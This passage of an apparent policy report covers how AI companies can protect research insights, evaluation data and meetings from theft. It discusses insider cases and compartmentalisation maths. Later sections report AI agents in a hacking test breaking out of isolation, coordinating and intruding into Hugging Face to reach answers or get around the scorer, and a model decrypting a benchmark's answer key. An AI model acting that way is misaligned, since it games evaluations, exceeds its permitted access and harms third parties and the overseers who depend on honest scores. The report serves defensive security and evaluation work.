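| Compromising existing logins | 3 | Finding a password in published code |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Stealing a secret key that the controls rely on |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Taking a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
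| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal code that its user may not open |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out a researcher in conversation at a conference |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop screen over its owner's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Planting malicious code in a library that researchers use |

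Thirty-eight of these come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are conversations designed to draw out secrets, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights. Five of the six don't require copying files.

The specialists rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. These attacks often succeed because the defender makes a mistake, so the attacker needs little skill. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, security testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around the offices of 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

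As in the study of weights, an attack counted if it merely brought the thief closer to the information, so "highly feasible" doesn't mean that an amateur can easily get a complete training recipe. One careless remark at a party would count. A spy might learn from it who runs a project, for example, and then go after that person's login.

The specialists largely agreed on what basic security involves and that companies need compartmentalisation and protection against insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding to stop radio signals escaping. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence considered them essential against states. People from intelligence agencies may know of attacks the others have never seen, but they may also be used to employers that can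 afford almost any precaution.

The specialists also disagreed about security measures that slow research. Both sides accepted that the threat was real, but they differed over whether the added protection justified the delay. That depends on how valuable a particular method is, so a company can't leave the decision to its security staff alone.

### Five levels and their cost in daily work

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are cumulative, like its levels for weights, and each builds on the corresponding weight level. A company may still aim for a higher level for its weights than for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

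Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden of each level mostly in general terms. The last column below gives examples of what the measures would mean for a researcher.

| Level | Main measures added | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models off the public internet; confidentiality agreements that cover insights; software that watches computers and networks for intruders | Very little |
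| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing; access by role; encrypted, centrally managed devices; security training; a set procedure for people who leave; protection for whistleblowers | Asking before reading another team's sensitive work |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names; administrator rights that expire; limits on copying and screenshots; no personal devices or USB drives; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Requesting access for each project; carrying separate devices; waiting for approval of outside code |
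| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; no outside AI coding assistants; searches at exits; review of publications | Working only at approved sites; leaving phones at the door; getting approval for foreign trips; reporting some personal relationships |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no one in more than one top compartment; shielded buildings; separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work; tight limits on travel; possibly living on site |

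In RAND's hypothetical example, a researcher needed to know only how a training recipe depended on the choice of data, but a colleague pasted the whole recipe into a chat channel. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the other team sends her a summary that answers her question without giving the recipe. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes the summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have not exchanged anything before. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

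At ISL5 the researcher doesn't know whom to ask. Her request goes through an administrative office, two people write the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her team on a removable drive. She gets the answer she needs at every level, but she would probably stop asking questions that were merely interesting.

ISL1 and ISL2 are cheap enough that any company with a valuable method should adopt them. ISL3 is a reasonable target for a leading AI developer because it is the first level designed to stop an employee who wants to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare its requirements to those already common in defence contracting. The case for ISL4 and ISL5 is weaker for a method that rivals will probably discover within months, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange.

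### Dividing up a group of 200

Suppose a research group of 200 people is developing a method that halves the cost of training, and all 200 can currently open everything. The method has four parts: the mix of training data, the design of the model, the training settings, and the software that spreads the work across thousands of chips. A separate team of 42 develops each part. Another 20 people test the finished models. The remaining 12, six leaders and six engineers who join the parts together, need to see the whole method.

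The group could divide up the work in five steps.

1. Classify the material. Each team decides which of its files would help a rival and marks them as restricted. Textbook techniques and ordinary tools stay open to everyone. If the teams restrict everything, people will spend their days asking for exceptions and stop taking the label seriously.
2. Split the repositories and channels. Each part of the method gets its own code repository, document folder and chat channel, with a code name that gives nothing away. The group also checks backups, search tools and AI assistants, any of which may still be able to reach all four parts. An assistant should be able to read only what the person using it may read.
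3. Grant access for a period. The head of each compartment approves named people for a particular task, for at most 90 days. Administrators get their extra powers for a few hours at a time. Someone who needs a single figure gets the figure, not access to the folder.
4. Log what people do. The system records who opens, copies or exports a restricted file, and stores the record where those people can't alter it. It raises an alert if someone starts collecting material from several compartments.
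5. Review the access. Every three months, the head of each compartment confirms the names on the list, and everyone else loses access automatically. Someone from outside the group also tries to get from one compartment into another.

These steps cut the number of people who can open the whole method from 200 to 12. The company can reduce it further with an ISL3 measure, a build system that combines the parts only while a training run is using them, so that the six engineers can start a run without reading them. The table uses the earlier holder formula and assumes, for illustration, that each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking what they know.

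| Arrangement | People who can open the whole method | Chance a year that at least one of them leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open to the group | 200 | 87% |
| Four compartments | 12 | 11% |
| Four compartments and automatic assembly | 6 | 6% |

The build system's administrators could still read everything, so they count as holders whenever they have those powers.

Compartments do much less to prevent leaks of individual parts. With four compartments, 180 people still know at least one part, so the chance that something leaks is about 84% a year. A thief who recruits one person from each team can also reassemble the method. If leaks are independent, the chance that all four teams of 42 have one in the same year is about 1.4%, but a determined state would deliberately target all four.

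The reduction also applies only to what the group discovers from now on, because people who have already read a repository will still know what was in it after it is closed. If a company waits until a method has proved valuable before restricting it, 200 people may already know it.

The limits also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other's work. Leaving aside the 12 with full access, the number of pairs of colleagues who can read each other's restricted work falls from about 17,600 to 3,600. Most of the pairs who lose access would never have had anything useful to tell each other, but nobody knows in advance which ones would. For example, the data team might notice errors in a batch of documents while the settings team, unaware of this, spends three weeks looking for the cause of a failed training run.

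The group can recover some of this by sharing problems without sharing methods. The data team could announce that a batch is faulty without revealing how it chose the documents. One of the leaders could also look for duplicated work. Sharing failed experiments needs more care, because RAND's researchers counted knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight, and it could save a rival months. Staff who find a safety problem also need a way to report it outside their compartment, or the limits meant to prevent theft will hide it from people who could fix it.

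### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on its AI data centres, a job that required access to confidential information. The indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarised in March 2024, accused him of copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. This got them past Google's software for stopping confidential data from leaving.

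According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, an average of about ten a week. An alarm for sudden mass downloads would probably miss that. He also allegedly spent about five months of that time in China, where investors heard that he was the chief technology officer of a start-up. In December 2023, while he was again in China, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

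Most of the stolen material concerned Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. This material would be very useful to someone building a rival data centre, but a thief without hardware would get more use from a short training trick. Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted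 of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, but theft of trade secrets does not.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release, and about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Ding stands convicted of theft, not espionage, so news stories that still describe him as convicted of stealing for China are out of date.

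Compartmentalisation might have kept some of the files from Ding, but he helped to build the system and would have needed many of them anyway. Limits on copying text out of source files, which RAND includes in ISL3, more directly address what he allegedly did. So does monitoring behaviour over months instead of checking single events. Google could hardly have blocked its own cloud service, but it could have restricted work laptops to company accounts.

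### Open access at OpenAI

Employees at OpenAI warned for years that too many colleagues had access to too much information, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

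OpenAI staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

Thieves can now use AI agents to search the repository, whose size and complexity may once have put some of them off. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach internal systems, including the repository. The engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Both cases suggest that a company should no longer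 rely on its files being hard to search.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the main repository doesn't contain all its code, its model weights or the critical details of its models. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

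The staff accounts are anonymous, and people who lost an internal argument may describe it unfairly. But OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict them. The company may keep its most critical details elsewhere while staff can still see a good deal about other teams' projects in the main repository. If so, OpenAI fell short of ISL2, which already requires teams to share sensitive research only with those who need it. Moving a quarter of the production engineers, if the source is right, would suggest that the company thought a lot of work remained.

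Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. It is easier for a company to choose speed over security when, as in the Gordon–Loeb example, other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

### Checking people before and after they join

AI companies have begun hiring people from US intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI also restricts access to parts of its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence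 Lab in a building that other employees can't enter.

These recruits know how foreign intelligence services approach people, and ordinary security engineers may not. They also bring habits from agencies whose staff accept intrusive checks as part of the job. But AI researchers can leave for a rival, and they may be less willing to report a mistake to a team that seems to suspect them.

OpenAI's staff training includes the example of a stranger who befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. It also tells employees not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning or kitchen staff are working for someone else. These habits cost almost nothing and address the ways of stealing information through people that RAND's specialists worried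 about most.

Companies can catch many job applicants who use false identities by verifying their identity, references and previous employment. In a filing before its shares were listed in November, Anthropic said that such people had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Checks at hiring can't identify someone who becomes a thief later. Ding had worked at Google for more than two years before his first alleged upload. A company therefore has to repeat its checks when people move to more sensitive work, and end their access on the day they leave.

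### Whether to restrict foreign nationals

Some officials in the Trump administration have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The best argument for restrictions is that a government can threaten relatives who live under its control, and even a loyal employee may have no good way to refuse its demands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights at ISL5 to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US citizens and residents.

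Opponents can point out that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many foreign nationals, and those who lose their jobs may take what they know to a competitor abroad. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will spy. Two of the spies RAND cites, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were American citizens with government clearances. Montes spied because of her political views and Hanssen for money.

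Comparing a ban with compartmentalisation helps to show what the ban would achieve. Suppose that 60 of the 200 researchers come from countries that might put pressure on them, and that each of these 60 has a 0.3% chance a year of passing on the method, while each of the other 140 has a 0.1% chance. These figures are invented, and assuming that the first group is three times as risky favours a ban.

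| Policy | Chance a year that someone passes on the whole method |
|---|---|
| All 200 can see it | 27% |
| The company removes the 60 | 13% |
| Only 12 can see it, including 4 of the 60 | 2% |

Removing the 60 would halve the risk, but the group would lose nearly a third of its researchers. Compartmentalisation would cut the risk by more than 90% without anyone losing a job. Also excluding the four foreign nationals among the 12 would lower the risk from 2% to about 0.8%. Excluding them might be worthwhile for a method with serious military uses, but not for most commercial methods.

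A company below ISL5 would do better to check everyone who can see a whole method, whatever their nationality. It can ask about debts, outside jobs and relatives whom a foreign state could threaten, and offer help to employees who come under pressure. People are more likely to report a threat if they don't expect to lose their job for it. US law also generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, so a company needs legal advice before it adopts a nationality rule.

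### Contractors and their logins

A contractor's employees may have the same access as the company's own staff, but the contractor hires and vets them and may be slow to tell the company when one leaves. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, says this happened on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited group.

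The essay describes people gaining access to the model, not stealing its weights or learning how Anthropic trained it. The immediate loss was control over who could use a model with unusual cyber abilities. An AI company can regain that control by closing the accounts, but it can't undo what the users have already done with the model.

Some contractors hold their clients' information on their own systems. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with specialists who write and grade training material, suffered a breach in 2026. A developer's instructions to such a company can reveal which skills the developer wants its next model to have and how it judges a good answer. A contractor that works for several competing developers may hold this information for all of them. After a breach, each client should assume that the thief saw everything it had sent until the logs indicate otherwise, even though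 the breach alone doesn't prove that the thief took any client's methods.

A contract should name the people who will have access and forbid the contractor to subcontract the work without permission. It should set a short deadline for reporting a suspected breach, perhaps 24 hours, and give the client the right to see the relevant logs. It should also require the contractor to delete the client's material when the job ends. These terms don't stop a thief, and a small contractor could never pay for the loss of a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The contract is useful mainly because it lets the client learn about a breach early and investigate it.

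A separate environment gives stronger protection. The contractor's staff log in to a client-controlled workspace that contains only the files they need for their task and blocks downloads. An intruder who takes over the contractor's network then still has to break into the client's workspace. Attackers reached the US retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning supplier, and they entered the US Office of Personnel Management with logins stolen from a subcontractor. A heating supplier's login should not provide a route to systems that hold customers' card details or a training recipe.

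The client also needs to be able to cut off access quickly. Each person should have a separate login, because the client can't shut a thief out of a shared one without stopping everyone else's work. If logins expire every evening, a thief can use a stolen one for hours at most, rather than for up to three months on a three-month project. The client should practise cutting off a contractor's access, including revoking passwords stored in software and ending sessions that are already open. If this takes two days in a rehearsal, it will probably take longer in a real case at a weekend.

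Software suppliers are harder to control because many have no contract with the company. In December 2022 hackers replaced a component of PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI researchers use, with a malicious version that took sensitive data from the machines where people installed it. RAND's specialists thought even amateurs could exploit this kind of weakness. ISL3 therefore requires companies to approve each outside component, keep using the version they have checked until they have reviewed the next one, and open unfamiliar code on a machine that holds no insights. Researchers will wait longer for new tools, but a week-old tool usually works just as well.

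## Protecting evaluation data

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but test questions are useful only when someone gives them to a model. Several organisations, including contractors, therefore end up with copies, which a breach like the one at Mercor can expose.

### What a leak does

Leaked answers can inflate a model's score without anyone meaning to cheat, because developers train models on text collected in bulk from the web. The remedy is to keep the answers offline and replace any question whose answer has leaked.

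A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the answers. If it knows the topics and format, it can gather similar training material. If it can run the test as often as it likes, it can keep whichever version scores best. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a model on a 100-question test, and each version has a true success rate of 40% on such questions. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will score about 49% on average. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator has to limit the number of runs, report only a total score, and hold some questions back for a final measurement.

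Tuning a model to a test can also make the model look safer than it is. A developer that knows which dangerous requests the test contains can train its model to refuse those requests and few others.

Some answer keys to biology, chemistry and hacking tests are dangerous in themselves. The key to a hacking test may be a collection of working attacks. The paper *ExploitGym* describes a test of 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine, and Linux. Each task gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must turn it into a working attack. The record of a successful run contains that attack, so it is as dangerous as the answer key and needs the same protection.

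Writing new questions can repair a test after a leak, but it can't stop people who obtained a working attack from using it. Evaluators should therefore limit dangerous material to a few holders and store it under strict controls from the start, then destroy it when they retire the test.

### How far a leak can raise a score

Suppose a model can really solve a share *s* of a test's questions. A fraction *f* of the answers then leaks, and the model now always gets those questions right. If the leak has nothing to do with how hard the questions are, the measured score is

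s + f(1 − s)

The model would have solved a fraction *s* of the questions anyway, and the leak lets it solve a fraction *f* of the rest. If *s* is 40% and *f* is 20%, the score is 52%.

The same leak adds only two points to the score of a model that can solve 90% of the questions. Leaks help weak models most, so they can change rankings as well as scores. The model in the example would rank above one that solves 50% without having seen the leaked questions.

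An evaluator can look for a leak by writing fresh questions of the same difficulty and comparing the two scores. With 100 old questions and 100 fresh ones, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.52 × 0.48/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) ≈ 7 percentage points

The 12-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before treating a difference as real, so a leak of this size can go unnoticed. The table gives the chance that the evaluator's comparison would pass that threshold.

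| Questions in each set | Chance of detecting the leak |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 68% |
| 300 | 84% |
| 500 | 97% |

Few institutes can afford 300 new research-level problems. Rewriting old ones, for example by changing the numbers so that the answer changes, gives stronger evidence for the same effort than writing new ones. Suppose an institute rewrites 100 questions. In the ideal case, the model gets 12 of them right in the original version but wrong in the rewritten one, and none the other way round. If the two versions were equally hard for the model, all 12 differences would favour the same version only about once in 2,000 comparisons. In practice the evidence is weaker, because real models are less consistent and a small change can make a problem easier or harder, but rewriting 100 questions is still more useful than writing 100 from scratch.

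### Private questions, markers and replacements

The simplest protection is not to publish the questions. FrontierMath is a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems, of which twelve are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, normally reports scores on the private problems.

A private test set stays fully private only if the company whose model is being tested never receives it. Many evaluators send their questions to the model through the company's ordinary paid service. This makes the set semi-private, because the questions reach the company's servers even though they are hidden from the public. The company could keep the questions and pay someone to solve them. An evaluator can ask the company to delete them but can't easily check that it did.

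Marker strings help prevent test data from being copied into training data by accident. Test creators put the same long random string in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. Anyone can also ask a finished model to complete the string, which it could hardly do by guessing. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests from 2022, uses such a marker. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the BIG-bench results out.

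The marker disappears when somebody copies a question into a forum post without it. It also doesn't stop a developer that doesn't search for it or wants to cheat. A model that can complete the marker may have learned it from a page about markers, so completing it is a reason to investigate the model but doesn't prove that the model was trained on the answers.

Encrypting the files stops web crawlers from collecting readable text, because crawlers don't decrypt what they find. OpenAI encrypts BrowseComp, its test of how well models find obscure facts online. But everyone who runs the test needs the key, and BrowseComp's is in the same file as the questions. That was adequate when only web crawlers were likely to access the file. An AI agent that can search the web and write programs can find the file and decrypt it during the test, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had done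 so. For a hazardous test, the evaluator should give the key only to named people.

Replacing the questions regularly limits how long a leak matters. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best AI scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026 on First Proof, a test of mathematical proof using problems that no model had seen before. With only ten questions, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the same model could easily have scored 4 or 8 on another ten. New questions may also be harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether models have improved. An evaluator can repeat a few old questions in each new batch to link the scores, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

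### Whose computer runs the test

A developer that runs a test on its own machines needs the questions and usually the answers, and outsiders have to trust its account of the test. OpenAI tested its o3 and o3-mini models on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement, and the results differed from Epoch's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons, including better supporting software, more computing power for each answer, and a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). Any of these could explain the gap without a leak.

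An evaluator that runs the test itself can keep the answers on its own systems and use the same settings for every company's models, as Epoch does for FrontierMath. But it must still send the questions to the developer's servers unless the developer shares its model weights. Developers will seldom agree to that, because each copy of the weights is another one to protect.

A neutral host could hold both the model and the questions, but a breach could then expose both. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent reached material belonging to CyberGym, an older hacking test, in a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. In Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Jingxuan He, one of CyberGym's creators, said he didn't know who had set up this copy. Many copies exist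 because developers need them to test their systems. Test creators can't protect copies they don't know about, so those behind widely used tests need to register everyone who receives the answers.

Confidential computing can keep a developer's model weights hidden from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions hidden from the developer. The developer sends encrypted weights to a sealed area of a processor, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for the secret model and questions. Such a trial can show that the procedure works, but not that it would withstand a determined attack on the hardware.

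Even perfect hardware would leave some problems. The developer could submit a different model from the one it sells, so the evaluator needs a digital fingerprint of the weights to compare with the released version. A developer that can submit many versions can use the scores alone to tune its model to the test. The evaluator also can't read the model's answers to see whether a low score came from a lack of ability or a scoring fault.

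### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, and a month later OpenAI announced a record score on it for o3. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch's January 2025 post *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had access to the solutions, except those for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

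Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch admitted it should have told them, and promised to tell future contributors about sponsorship and access before they took part.

OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critic urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. People at OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's defenders could point out that a test this expensive needs a sponsor, and that a developer benefits from a test its models haven't seen.

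That last argument is only partly convincing. A developer wants an accurate measurement while it is deciding how to train a model, but it wants a high score when it announces the model. The public evidence shows that OpenAI had an opportunity to misuse the answers, not that it did. However, a promise not to train on the problems would still have let OpenAI choose training material that resembled them, and no outsider could check a promise to avoid either.

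The holdout was meant to make such a check possible, but OpenAI would still receive the questions and could have them solved. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Even at two days each, solving all 50 would take 100 working days, which a large AI company could easily pay for.

The holdout's other weakness is its small size, which means it could expose wholesale copying but not a modest advantage. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems without having seen them, and has memorised 20% of the 250 that OpenAI could see in full. The gap between its scores on those 250 and on the 50 in the holdout would be about 1.6 standard errors, so the comparison would usually miss the leak. The model would need to have memorised about 35% of the 250 for the comparison to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

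A holdout also helps only if people can see the results. In 2025 the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that scores for the part withheld from OpenAI didn't seem to be public. An evaluator with a sponsor should withhold the questions and answers of a randomly chosen holdout from the sponsor, and publish the scores on the holdout and on the remaining questions side by side. It should also get the sponsor's promises in writing, although a contract penalizes cheating only if somebody finds out.

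### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

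OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. According to Axios, Hugging Face's technical report also described the five customer datasets the agents reached as containing solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym tasks. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) states more cautiously that the names and files in the datasets "suggest a connection" to the two tests.

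Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reached a different conclusion about the motive. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

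In ExploitGym, a model proves that its attack worked by submitting a secret string, the flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper about the test and expected the scorer to examine the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They looked for a way past this check in records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face. The attack faded partly because they found nothing there that helped.

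Wijk and colleagues say the agents were wrong to expect such a check. He, who also helped create ExploitGym, told Doan and Anderson that its designers had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them. OpenAI may have run the test without using that mechanism for scoring, but neither account makes this clear.

The later investigation is better evidence of the agents' motive than OpenAI's first account, which OpenAI called preliminary. The investigators had about 1,300 records that included the agents' own reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the material. They acknowledged that they could not rule out errors or deception in its analysis. In its August technical report, OpenAI still described the agents' goal as solving the evaluation tasks, which could include looking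 for answers or for a way around the scorer.

Someone who knows how to deceive the scorer can fake a pass on every question, while a stolen answer spoils only one. An evaluator should therefore guard its scoring code and the records of past runs as carefully as the answer key. It should also check that the scoring would still work if the model had a full description of the method, since a published paper or a lucky guess may reveal it.

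The incident is good evidence that test material can attract a capable intruder. It gives little indication of how much states or criminal gangs want that material, because the agents sought it for a task OpenAI had given them. Evaluators have to plan for outside intruders as well as the models they test. A model taking a hacking test may attack the environment that holds the test, so the answers should be on a separate system it cannot reach. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a run. On 27 June an alarm led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

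Faults in the test contributed too. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the 898 tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Finding and removing such tasks before a test begins is therefore a security measure as well as a scientific one.

### Errors that outsiders cannot find

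Outsiders can't correct errors in an answer key they aren't allowed to see. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, cited known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, a total of 147 out of 350 (42%).

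Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This is a company blog and not strong evidence, but one would expect higher scores, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. If a third of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 60% of the problems will score about 40%. That distortion is larger than the one from the leak in the earlier example, and in the opposite direction.

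Accidental errors in an answer key can help reveal whether a model has seen it. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that hasn't seen it can hardly score above 67%, and a model that repeats the wrong answers probably has. Evaluators should therefore keep the faulty version after correcting it and check whether any model matched its errors suspiciously often.

The errors lasted partly because secrecy removed the chance that a stranger would notice a mistake and report it for free. But OpenAI could also see most of the FrontierMath solutions, and a second reader is little help unless someone asks that reader to check them. Research-level problems are also easy to get wrong, and publishing them wouldn't guarantee that anyone spent days checking each one.

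A small outside audit can replace much of that without giving up the test. If 42% of the problems contain errors and independent mathematicians check twelve chosen at random, there is about a 0.1% chance that all twelve are sound and about a 94% chance that at least three are faulty. The twelve problems Epoch has published could serve this purpose only if it had picked them at random, because an organiser choosing examples would naturally prefer ones it trusted. Even if all twelve audited problems had to be discarded, FrontierMath would lose less than 4% of its questions.

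The evaluator can use AI to check the rest, as Epoch did, but sending the problems and answers to a company's model gives that company the whole test. The evaluator should instead run a model on its own machines or use one whose developer already has the material. For a hazardous test, the auditors should work at the evaluator's premises and take nothing away. The evaluator can then publish how many questions they checked and how many were wrong, so that outsiders can judge how far to trust the scores without seeing the answers.

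## Protecting meetings, messages and minutes

Someone who steals the record of a private meeting can learn more than the participants' plans and negotiating limits. If officials from several countries discuss inspections of AI companies, a transcript would also show where members of a delegation disagree, and so whom an adversary should lobby. If a company's representative mentions that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations, the thief learns of an ability the public hasn't heard about.

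Someone who obtains private remarks can also use them to pressure the speaker. An official might mention a debt, or say something about a minister that would end a career. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, said in the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that thieves may be looking for personal secrets as well as technical ones.

Many policy meetings rely on the Chatham House Rule, named after the London foreign-affairs institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use and repeat what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. An organiser who wants the substance kept private has to ask for that separately. The rule also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't protect against intruders.

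### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier, hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

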